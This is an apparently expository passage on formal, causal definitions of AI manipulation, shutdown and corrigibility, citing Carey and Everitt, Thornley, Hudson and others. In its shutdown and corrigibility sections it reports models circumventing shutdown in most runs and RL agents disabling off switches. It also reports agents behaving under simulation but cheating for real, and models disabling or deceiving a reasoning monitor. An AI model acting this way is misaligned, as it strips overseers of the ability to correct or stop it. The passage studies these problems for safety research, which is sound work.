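An agent with no incentive to change people's preferences may change them anyway. If the polarising post in the table got 5 clicks today instead of 3, its path-specific total would be 8, compared with 7 for the mild post. The recommender would show the polarising post, and the user's taste would narrow just as before, but as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 because the ice-cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on that path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long way.

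However, the second agent takes the short path if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes knocks the person in by accident. It then used the empty path, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. They consider this an advantage because the agent responds to changes in the world without trying to cause them.

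They also tried path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users grew slightly more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as fair to influence. Over 100 repetitions, all three ways of setting the baseline slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with about the same accuracy and no noticeable change in loyalty. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because users kept seeing the same topics.

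Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its behaviour without the incentive is safe, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable because people already think for themselves amid influences from many directions, but they say that stability is hard to prove.

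An alternative is to penalise the agent for changes in a user's preferences. This discourages it from causing changes as a side effect, but can also give it a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. For example, if any change in a user's taste is penalised and a friend is about to get her interested in jazz, a recommender could get a higher reward by steering her away from jazz. A path-specific objective gives the recommender no reason to cause or prevent the change.

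If manipulation requires intent, the path-specific recommender doesn't manipulate anyone, because it changes users' tastes only as a side effect. If manipulation is defined by the effect on the user, it may. Both definitions need interventions, but the first needs them to establish how the agent's utility depends on preferences, and the second to establish how preferences depend on the agent.

### Mutual information without influence

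A correlational definition would avoid these complications by measuring how much a system's messages and people's opinions depend on each other. The standard measure is mutual information, the amount that learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a message D and an opinion O,

$$I(D;O)=\sum_{d,o}P(d,o)\,\log_2\frac{P(d,o)}{P(d)\,P(o)}$$

Mutual information is zero if two variables are independent, and at most 1 bit if each has two possible values. It detects any form of dependence, including nonlinear dependence that a correlation coefficient can miss.

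The mutual information is about 0.28 bits in both versions of the town debating a tram line, although only one of the apps changes minds. Mutual information and influence can diverge further with more extreme apps. One app knows each user's settled opinion and always shows her the post that agrees with it. Another shows everybody the same persuasive post in favor of the tram.

| App | Support without the app | Support with the app | Mutual information |
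|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| Same persuasive post for everyone | 50% | 80% | 0 bits |

The predictor gets the highest possible mutual information score without changing anyone's opinion. The persuasive app changes the opinions of 30% of the town but scores zero, because a message that never varies has no mutual information with anything. Defining manipulation as high mutual information would therefore count the harmless predictor as manipulative and fail to count the persuasive app.

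Assigning the messages at random corrects both scores. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each user. With the first app, the coin decides which of the two posts she sees. Her opinion doesn't depend on the coin, so the mutual information falls to 0. With the second app, the coin decides whether she sees the persuasive post or nothing. Support is then 80% in one group and 50% in the other, and the mutual information is about 0.07 bits. So the formula can measure influence quite well if someone outside the system sets the messages at random, which is an intervention.

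### Boundaries as directed Markov blankets

The mathematician Andrew Critch has proposed a more careful use of mutual information. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022), he aims to define the boundary of a living system, such as a cell, a person or a community, so that an AI system could respect it. He hopes to address several problems, including that people's preferences may change over time.

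Critch divides the complete state of the world at each time step into four parts. For a person, they might be:

- V, her "viscera", meaning everything inside her, including her opinions;
- A, the active boundary, through which she acts;
- P, the passive boundary, through which she perceives;
- E, the environment, including any AI system.

A transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state of the world from the present one. Ideally, the environment would affect her insides and actions only by way of what she perceives. Critch calls any departure from this infiltration and measures it as

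$$\text{Infil}=\operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \,\big|\, V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

The vertical bar means "given", and Agg combines the values for all time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is zero if the state of the environment gives no information about the person's next insides and actions beyond what her present insides, actions and perceptions already give. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures how much information leaves her other than through her actions.

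This measure correctly gives the perfect predictor a score of zero, because V already contains the user's opinion and the app's knowledge of it adds nothing. The conditioning also prevents false alarms in general. The transition rule determines the probabilities of the next state from the present one, so once V, A and P are known, E can help to predict the user's next state only if the rule makes that state depend on E. When the description of the present is complete, no hidden common cause can produce the dependence.

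The record must be complete, though, and no real record is. Suppose an auditor knows the user's opinion only from a survey that is wrong 20% of the time, while the app knows her true opinion. Given the survey answer, the app's choice of post then carries about 0.72 bits of information about her next answer, assuming she gives that one correctly. The harmless predictor would again look like a strong influence.

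Critch's infiltration measure also gives the persuasive post a score of zero. The user reads the post, so it is part of P, which the formula conditions on. Even a feed that showed different persuasive posts to different people would score zero. The measure excludes perception by design, because perception is a legitimate way to influence a person, but this means it can't detect any manipulation that works through what the user reads or hears.

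Infiltration can also be zero for influence that bypasses perception, if that influence never varies. Suppose a shop pumps an odourless gas through its ventilation to make customers less careful with money. If it does so only on randomly chosen days, the state of the air helps to predict how a customer will behave, and infiltration is positive. If it does so every day, anyone who sees the shop around her is certain to be breathing the gas. The state of the air then adds nothing to what we can predict from P, so infiltration falls to zero even though the shop is drugging more customers.

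The probability distribution could include days without gas, even though they never occur. The transition rule would then have to specify how customers behave on such days, and for a real shop that is a claim about what would happen if somebody switched off the gas. Critch's framework already contains claims of this kind, so his definition is not purely correlational. He says the boundary "approximately causally separates" inside from outside, draws the separation as a causal diagram in Pearl's style, and uses mutual information to measure how closely the world fits the diagram.

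### Statistical blankets and causal boundaries

Critch calls his boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. In statistics, a variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables. Once we know their values, the rest of the variables in the model don't help us predict it any better. This is a property of the probability distribution, and it doesn't determine the direction of influence.

Suppose that once we know a user's mood, knowing an app's tone doesn't help us predict her clicks any better. Her mood is then a statistical blanket separating tone from clicks. This would be true if the tone set her mood and her mood drove her clicks, but also if clicking on angry posts set her mood and the app then adapted its tone to it. The app is changing her behaviour in the first case and reacting to it in the second, but the statistical blanket is the same.

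The neuroscientist Karl Friston describes organisms as having Markov blankets. Critics have accused his school of confusing models with reality, arguing that a blanket in a model isn't necessarily a physical boundary. Critch avoids some of this problem by dividing the blanket into active and passive parts and by following the order of events in time. But the distinction between parts that control and parts that the environment controls is itself causal.

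Chris Lakin, who wrote an explanation of Critch's idea, suggested in an online discussion with Tom Everitt that infiltration could define manipulation objectively. Lakin doubted that "covert" influence was a coherent notion, because almost anything can appeal to somebody's biases. Everitt asked whether all information would then count as infiltration, since it all changes the state of a person's brain. Lakin replied with the example of a bacterium, for which whatever enters through channels in the membrane is acceptable but whatever pierces the membrane isn't.

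Everitt answered that he meant influence that bypasses a person's rational deliberation. He thought a Markov blanket might be able to express this, but the membrane would be hard to define. Manipulative and honest messages both arrive through the eyes and ears. The definition needs a variable that honest messages pass through and manipulative ones bypass, and finding that variable seems to be most of the original problem.

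Critch's own account of consent partly achieves this. When two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA, they cross each other's boundaries, but neither violates the other's if each opens according to its own decision rule. Similarly, a message might be called manipulative if it changes a person's opinion in a way that her own decision rule would not have allowed. But applying this definition requires knowing what her decision rule would have done without the interference.

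Someone would also have to find these boundaries in the world. Lakin suggests in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* that an AI system might find them by causal discovery, the search for causal structure in data or experiments. The blanket would then depend on the kind of causal model that a statistical definition was supposed to avoid.

### An experiment on covert persuasion

A randomised experiment can measure a system's influence without a full causal model or a theory of boundaries. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the covert persuasion. The third used the same version as the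 second group, then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

After eight weeks, covert persuasion had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force its users to have.

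Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their politics, reading habits and everything else that might affect their opinions. The difference in their opinions afterwards therefore estimates the effect of an intervention, do(chatbot = covert) against do(chatbot = unmodified), without a list of possible confounders. The experiment would also detect the effect of a message that never varied, because the comparison group doesn't receive it.

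Mutual information would be a misleading measure of manipulation in such an experiment, because it can fall as a chatbot changes more opinions. Suppose a chatbot always argues against the user's initial view, on an issue that divides users evenly. If it persuades nobody, the side it takes is always the opposite of the user's final view, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. This falls to about 0.53 bits if the chatbot converts 10% of users on each side, and to zero if it converts half of them.

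The covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, so its small effect combines how often that happened with how persuasive the hidden arguments were. The arguments themselves were therefore not necessarily weak. Everyone assigned to the open conversation, by contrast, discussed the policy. The combined figure is probably more useful for judging how such a chatbot would affect a population. It is also an average, so opposite effects on different people could cancel out, as with the tram posts.

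The experiment measures influence, which alone isn't manipulation. The openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert chatbot, but most people would consider the covert chatbot more manipulative, because it hid what it was doing and the researchers had built it to change people's minds. If manipulation means intentional and covert influence, the researchers built in the intention and the covertness, and the trial measured how much the chatbot influenced people.

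### A decision the person would not otherwise have taken

The European Union's AI Act includes a counterfactual in its legal test for manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must thereby cause them to take a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines accordingly call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

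A correlation between a technique and people's decisions doesn't meet this test, because a shop's app may show countdown clocks only to customers who were going to buy anyway.

Even a randomised trial may not show whether a misleading page changed a particular customer's decision. Suppose that 50% of customers sign a contract when they see a plain page and 60% sign when the page has a misleading countdown clock. By the same reasoning that bounded the harm from a medical treatment, between 10 and 50 of every 100 people who see the clock sign only because of it. If a customer signed after seeing the clock, the probability that she would not have signed without it is therefore between 17% and 83%. The trial still proves that the clock changed some decisions, which may be enough for a regulator concerned with customers as a group.

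The words "objective or effect" also mean that a path-specific objective is not a complete defence, because a system with no incentive to distort anyone's behaviour could still do so. The prohibition would then depend on whether the system used one of the listed techniques, and deciding whether a technique was "purposefully manipulative" would again require judging intent.

The Act leaves much of this undefined. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) comments on the European Parliament's draft, which already contained the counterfactual test. It proposes that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI system's influence and the absence of manipulation. This would be circular as part of a definition of manipulation, because the Act identifies manipulation partly by the harm it does to informed decisions.

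Franklin and colleagues also objected that the draft protected behaviour but not preferences, and the adopted article still refers to behaviour. A system that learns what people like changes what it shows them, which changes what they do and, over time, what they like. If it shifts a user's preferences and she makes a harmful decision years later, that decision may perfectly match her preferences by then. To show that she would not otherwise have made it, one would have to work out what she would have come to prefer without the system. Farquhar and colleagues need the same baseline for their objective.

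## Does obeying every past request show that humans are in control?

A system can also escape human control through manipulation, by persuading people not to press the off switch. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot could steer conversations so that users never ask it to stop, or it could ignore their requests to stop, for example by opening a new chat window and carrying on.

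Suppose the log shows that the chatbot stopped every time a user asked. The chatbot seems to be under control, but that description would also be true of a log in which no user asked it to stop.

### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt model the situation as a chain of five variables:

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

D₁ is how the chatbot conducts the conversation. H is the user's request, with H = 0 if she asks it to shut down. D₂ is whether the chatbot tries to obey, S is 0 if it has shut down, and U is the user's utility, where zero is neutral. D₂ and S are separate because the chatbot may have set up other programs that carry on its work, and it counts as shut down only if those stop too.

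A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. If somebody made the request, the system would certainly shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the user asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she expects to be worse off with the system's actual behaviour than with a shutdown.
- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, where U_{S=0} is the utility she would get if S were set to 0. On average, shutting the system down leaves her no worse off than neutral.

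Requiring caution closes a loophole in which a chatbot never has to disobey because switching it off would harm the user more than leaving it on. For example, it might become the only place where she keeps her medical records, so that leaving it on does her 1 unit of harm and switching it off does her 5. A vigilant user would then leave it on.

There is also a weak form of the definition, which replaces obedience with obedience on distribution:

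$$P(S\neq 0,\ H=0)=0$$

This condition contains no do-operator. It only rules out a system that keeps running when asked to stop, so an agent can meet it trivially by making sure nobody ever asks.

### How much the proof uses

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that the user's expected utility is at least zero. In any situation that occurs, if the user expects to do worse with the system's actual behaviour than with a shutdown, she asks it to stop because she is vigilant. It then stops, and she gets exactly what a shutdown would have given her. Otherwise, she expects to do at least as well as with a shutdown. Averaging over all situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and by caution E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

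The proof uses obedience only in situations where the user does ask the system to stop. Obedience on distribution covers all of these, so this weaker form guarantees the same benefit. Vigilance also rules out the trivial case where a chatbot counts as obedient because it flatters unhappy users so that they never ask it to stop. Some of these users stay silent when they would be better off without the chatbot, so they are not vigilant. The intervention on H therefore adds nothing to the guarantee that the user benefits.

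The weak form still depends on interventions, because vigilance and caution both refer to a forced shutdown. Using recorded shutdowns instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of a chatbot's users depend on it for reminders to take their medicine and never switch it off, while the others switch it off every evening and lose nothing. The average utility among users whose chatbot shut down, E[U | S=0], is 0. If a forced shutdown would give each dependent user a utility of −10, E[U_{S=0}] is −5, so the chatbot isn't cautious.

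### People who change their minds

The do-operator in the obedience condition matters when people's wishes change. In 2020, Alexander Turner proposed that a system leaves humans in control if it would still serve them after such a change, a property he called non-obstruction. In Carey and Everitt's version, a policy is non-obstructive if people would do at least as well with it as with a shutdown, even after a given change in their values and requests.

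They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every such change that doesn't itself make people less vigilant. To show that obedience is necessary, they take a situation in which the system would ignore a request, and suppose that the human makes the request there and is harmed by being ignored. If the harm is large enough, she would have done better with a shutdown.

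Suppose everyone in a town enjoys talking to a chatbot. Each user gets a utility of 1 if it keeps running and 0 if it stops, and nobody has ever asked it to stop. Later, the users come to dislike it, so each now gets a utility of -1 if it keeps running, and they all ask it to stop.

| | Chatbot that would stop | Chatbot that would open a new window |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on record before the change | None | None |
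| Utility before the change | 1 | 1 |
| P(S=0 given do(H=0)) | 1 | 0 |
| Utility after the change | 0 | −1 |

Before the change, both chatbots meet the weak definition and have identical records. Only one of them leaves people able to change their minds.

*Noninterference* offered a way to state such a difference without a do-operator, and the same is possible here. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates obedience using the function that gives the next state of the world for each human reply. If the reply is "off", the system must have shut down by the next state. Since the function also covers replies the human never gives, this is an intervention in a different notation. It is a mild one because a request is an input. But the chatbot's own input-output map may not be enough to check the condition, since shutdown also depends on whether any helper programs stop.

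Testers can measure obedience by making the request themselves. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns existing records of AI agents at work into tests by inserting a shutdown request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

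Thorstad adds that in later tests on three leading models, explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance. Obedience can therefore depend heavily on the wording of the request, which the single variable H does not represent.

### Shutting down at the right times without obeying

Carey and Everitt also consider a policy that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask. Suppose half the users like talking to the chatbot and get a utility of 1 if it keeps running, while the other half dislike it and get −1. Everyone gets 0 if it stops. Without manipulation, users ask it to stop exactly when they dislike it. Manipulation reverses their requests, so those who like it ask it to stop and those who dislike it ask it to keep running.

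The manipulative chatbot does the opposite of what each user requests, so it stops for every user who dislikes it and stays on for every user who likes it. Average utility is 1/2, the same as for a chatbot that obeys users without manipulating them. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, and both policies qualify.

Suppose users come to care only about being obeyed, with a utility of 1 if the chatbot does as they ask and −1 if it doesn't. The manipulative chatbot always does the opposite of what they ask, so their utility is −1. A forced shutdown would give an average utility of 0, because half of the users ask for a shutdown. The obedient chatbot would give 1. The manipulative policy therefore served people's original interests but took the decision away from them.

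In this example, the record does reveal the problem, because half of the users asked the chatbot to stop and it kept going. A log of requests can prove that humans lack control, but it can't prove that they have it, even if the chatbot obeyed every request. A log of user satisfaction would not have revealed the problem.

Shutdown instructability doesn't rule out all manipulation either. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the net effect is good, a vigilant human has no need to shut it down. Their definition covers only the system's behavior and its effects, so a ban on *trying* to manipulate people would need a formal account of intent, which the next section discusses.

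### Learning from overridden actions

People can also take control without making a request, by overriding a system's action as it happens. Whether a system learns to resist this depends on the causal assumptions built into its learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose executed action may differ from the one their policy chose, for instance because a supervisor stepped in.

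Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value Q(s, a) of carrying out action a in state s:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. Using the maximum means assuming that the agent will be able to carry out the best action in the next state. Another algorithm, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the average value of the actions that the environment actually carries out, including overrides.

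Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, but a supervisor stops half of its trips, and it gets nothing for those. The robot can disable its off switch, which reduces its reward by 1. Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to the direct route and 9 to disabling the switch, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Empirical Sarsa assigns a value of 5 to the direct route, so the robot disables the switch.

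Langlois and Everitt draw an influence diagram for what each algorithm optimises. In the diagram for Q-learning, overrides have no effect on the actions carried out, although in reality they do. Virtual Sarsa also ignores overrides, because it uses the next action from the agent's own policy instead of the one carried out. An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward, does not assume that overrides have no effect.

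Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms on small grids. On one grid, the agent could disable its off switch. On another, it could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random.

| Algorithm | Overrides it takes into account | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | None | No | Yes |
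| Empirical Sarsa | Later ones, but not the present one | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | All | Yes | No |

No algorithm did the right thing on both grids, because a supervisor's override and a drunken stumble both replace the agent's chosen action with another. A designer can get the right result from Q-learning by recording the action the agent chose instead of the one it carried out, which treats the effects of whisky as part of the environment. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that methods of this kind work by treating human overrides as internal to the agent. As with reward tampering, somebody has to specify which part of the world is the control mechanism.

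In another test, the agent could complete a real task for a reward of 2 or exploit a flaw in it for 3. A supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation. If the policy cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave in the simulation and cheat on the real task. Q-learning cheated in both and got caught, which Langlois and Everitt consider safer because it makes the flaw obvious.

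Q-learning estimates an interventional quantity, although nothing in its formula looks like an intervention. Q(s, a) is the value that would follow if the agent carried out action a in state s, even if a supervisor usually prevents it. Langlois and Everitt's proof that Q-learning converges requires every action to occur in every state again and again. If the supervisor always blocked an action, there would be no data on it, as with the news app that never varied its posts.

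### Indifference to the request

Another approach changes the agent's objective so that it doesn't care whether anyone asks it to stop. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists requirements that Soares and co-authors set in 2015 for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should have an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button, but no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

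Under *utility indifference*, as *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains, an agent that shuts down receives whatever reward it would otherwise have expected. Let R^N be its normal reward and R^S a reward for shutting down properly. According to Carey and Everitt, the compensation leads the agent to choose its earlier actions so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$$

This is its expected normal reward given that nobody asks it to stop. *Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the agent maximise

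$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid do(H=0)]$$

Suppose a chatbot's normal reward is the number of minutes a user talks to it. Half of its users are interested and would talk for 60 minutes if they didn't ask it to stop, while the other half are bored and would talk for 10. After a friendly opening, half of each group ask it to stop. A rude opening makes all of the bored users ask, but none of the interested ones. If a bored user didn't ask, the rude opening would cut her conversation to 4 minutes.

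| Opening | Average minutes given H = 1 | Average minutes under do(H = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 35 | 35 |
| Rude | 60 | 32 |

Under utility indifference, the chatbot opens rudely because everyone except the interested users then asks it to stop, which raises the average utility among those who remain. The chatbot is friendly under causal indifference because driving people away doesn't improve the average.

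The two methods also lead the chatbot to prepare differently for a shutdown. Suppose the chatbot can create a helper program that nobody can switch off, which raises its normal reward from 10 to 12, and the penalty for not fully shutting down is 100. Utility indifference compensates the chatbot for this penalty as well, so the chatbot creates the helper. Causal indifference gives 12 − 100 = −88 with the helper and 10 without it, so the chatbot doesn't create it. This difference comes from removing the compensation, not from the do-operator.

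Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain assumptions, utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable policy and causal indifference produces a fully shutdown instructable one. The result for utility indifference assumes that every request has positive probability, since otherwise the conditional expectation may be undefined. Causal indifference doesn't need this assumption.

Both proofs also assume that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system gains reward by manipulating its operator, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown that she wants. Under both methods, the system manipulates her, and her expected utility is −1/4, lower than if it had shut down. Putting an intervention into the objective doesn't make the agent keep its operator informed.

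### Agents that don't care how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) defines shutdown safety through an agent's choices. In his terms, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown.

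He proves that this implies *neutrality*, given some conditions he expects any competent agent to meet. A neutral agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. In his example, an agent that wants only paperclips can either allow a shutdown or use one paperclip's worth of resources to resist it.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
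|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists the shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time, and it allows the shutdown because doing so gives more paperclips in both cases.

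This comparison conditions on the shutdown time instead of setting it, and the difference matters in another of Thornley's examples. An agent has earned \$2, and a coin toss decides whether it can earn \$3 more. After a bad toss, the agent keeps running and earns nothing more. After a good toss, there is an 80% chance that somebody shuts the agent down before it earns the \$3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that would resist shutdown on its behalf after a good toss, cutting that chance to 20%.

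If the agent reaches the last step, its average earnings are (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = \$2.50 without the robot and (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 = \$3.33 with it. If the agent doesn't reach the last step, it has \$2 either way. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot. But if somebody set the shutdown time from outside so that the agent always reached the last step, the agent would average \$3.50 with or without the robot, so it wouldn't build the robot if doing so cost anything.

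Thornley calls such behaviour "managing the news". The chatbot with the rude opening also behaved this way. Thornley expects it to cause few problems in practice, because the agent must be able to bind itself in advance, and doing so uses up resources.

Neutral agents also take risks that an ordinary agent would avoid. Suppose stealing earns \$2 now and working earns \$1, and an agent that keeps running earns another \$100. The agent gets shut down 99% of the time if it steals and 1% of the time if it works. Working earns about \$100 on average and stealing about \$3, but a neutral agent steals because stealing earns more for any given shutdown time. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

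Thorstad compares this reasoning to a tax-dodger who notes that he will be richer for not paying, whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad argues that the lost performance can be arbitrarily large. Thornley had already answered a similar objection about a car owner who refuses to pay \$10 for protection because he would be \$10 better off whether or not somebody smashes his windscreen. The owner's reasoning fails because he would rather pay and keep his windscreen intact than save the money and have his windscreen smashed. Thornley replies that a neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one.

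*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training such agents by giving them less reward if they keep choosing trajectories of the same length. Thornley reports that this worked well for simple agents.

The definition of preference refers to what the agent *would* choose if offered two options, so it contains an intervention, though only on the agent's inputs. It requires no model of how people decide to make a request, but it doesn't guarantee obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense. Thornley describes a neutral agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site is convenient, after which nobody can shut it down.

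### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through approved channels, including shutdown, never changed its goal. The definition compares the real transition probabilities with altered ones in which the agent keeps its goal, so it is explicitly interventional, though it doesn't use a do-operator.

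Hudson gives a recipe for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one. The agent first gains the ability to refuse updates at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort preventing them. Its reward for each action is then the total reward it would expect under the original goal if it refused, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts:

$$R_C(s,a,\text{accept or refuse})=Q(s,a,\text{refuse})+\delta\cdot[\text{accept}]$$

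The agent maximizes only this immediate reward. Suppose it can either go straight to a target, risking a shutdown request on the way, or make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests.

| Action | Original value | Reward after the transformation (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press button first, refuse | 8 | 8 |
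| Press button first, accept | 8 | 8.1 |

The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown if asked. Calculating its reward requires knowing what would have happened if it had refused, even though it never refuses in the end. Hudson suggests that during training, a choice to accept should take effect only with some probability, which falls as training goes on. The random refusals provide the missing data, just as random posts did for the news app.

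In a gridworld like the one in the example, the transformed agents usually behaved as intended, while agents trained by standard methods almost never did. Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on coding tasks from *ImpossibleBench* that a model can pass only by cheating. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. These are the averages for the three models:

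| | Goal: pass the tests | Same goal, told they can disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to cheat | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformed goal almost eliminated attempts to avoid shutdown but did not reduce cheating, as expected, since the method makes a goal corrigible without improving it. Hudson only described the new goal in the prompt, so the result shows that these models can follow such a goal but does not show that training would instil it.

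The transformation discourages an agent from preventing updates only if preventing them leaves the agent worse off. Hudson therefore advises developers to build update channels so that disrupting them leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. An agent could still block a channel as a side effect, as with the factory on top of the button.

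## Can intent be defined by what best predicts behaviour?

A company can't enforce a rule against *trying* to manipulate people unless it can find out what its AI system is trying to do. We often infer other people's aims from what predicts their behaviour. If assuming that a colleague wants a promotion explains why she stays late at the office, we conclude that she wants one.

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms, an observer takes the *physical stance* when she predicts a system's behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. She takes the *intentional stance* when she treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its beliefs and desires. She may ascribe a goal to the system if doing so helps her predict its behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the view as holding that there is no further truth,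 independent of observers, about whether the system is a goal-directed agent. This defines intent in terms of prediction, without mentioning interventions.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the two stances into a statistical test. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which chooses outputs that serve a goal. Each description is a weighted average over many particular devices or goals, and each assigns a probability to the system's outputs y given its inputs x. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

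$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

where M_g is the probability of the outputs under the goal-seeking description and M_d their probability under the mechanical one.

As a small example with one goal and one device, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can move in four directions. Under the goal-seeking description, it heads for its charger and makes the best move 90% of the time. Under the mechanical description, it keeps straight on 70% of the time and takes each of the other directions 10% of the time. The cleaner makes five moves along the only shortest route to the charger, three straight on and two turns. These moves have a probability of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 under the goal-seeking description and 0.7³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0034 under the mechanical one. If the two descriptions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the cleaner is an agent is 0.59/(0.59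 + 0.0034), or about 99%.

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the goal-seeking description made its moves about 900 times as probable as the mechanical one did. When it ran in circles, the mechanical description made its moves more than 200 million times as probable as the goal-seeking one did. The test allows for some incompetence, since a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

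The result also depends on how much the observer penalises complicated descriptions. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the board game Go, is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short. Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability is subjective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from behaviour or internal states. If so, a developer and a regulator could disagree about the same logs without either making a mistake.

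### Two goals that predict the same moves

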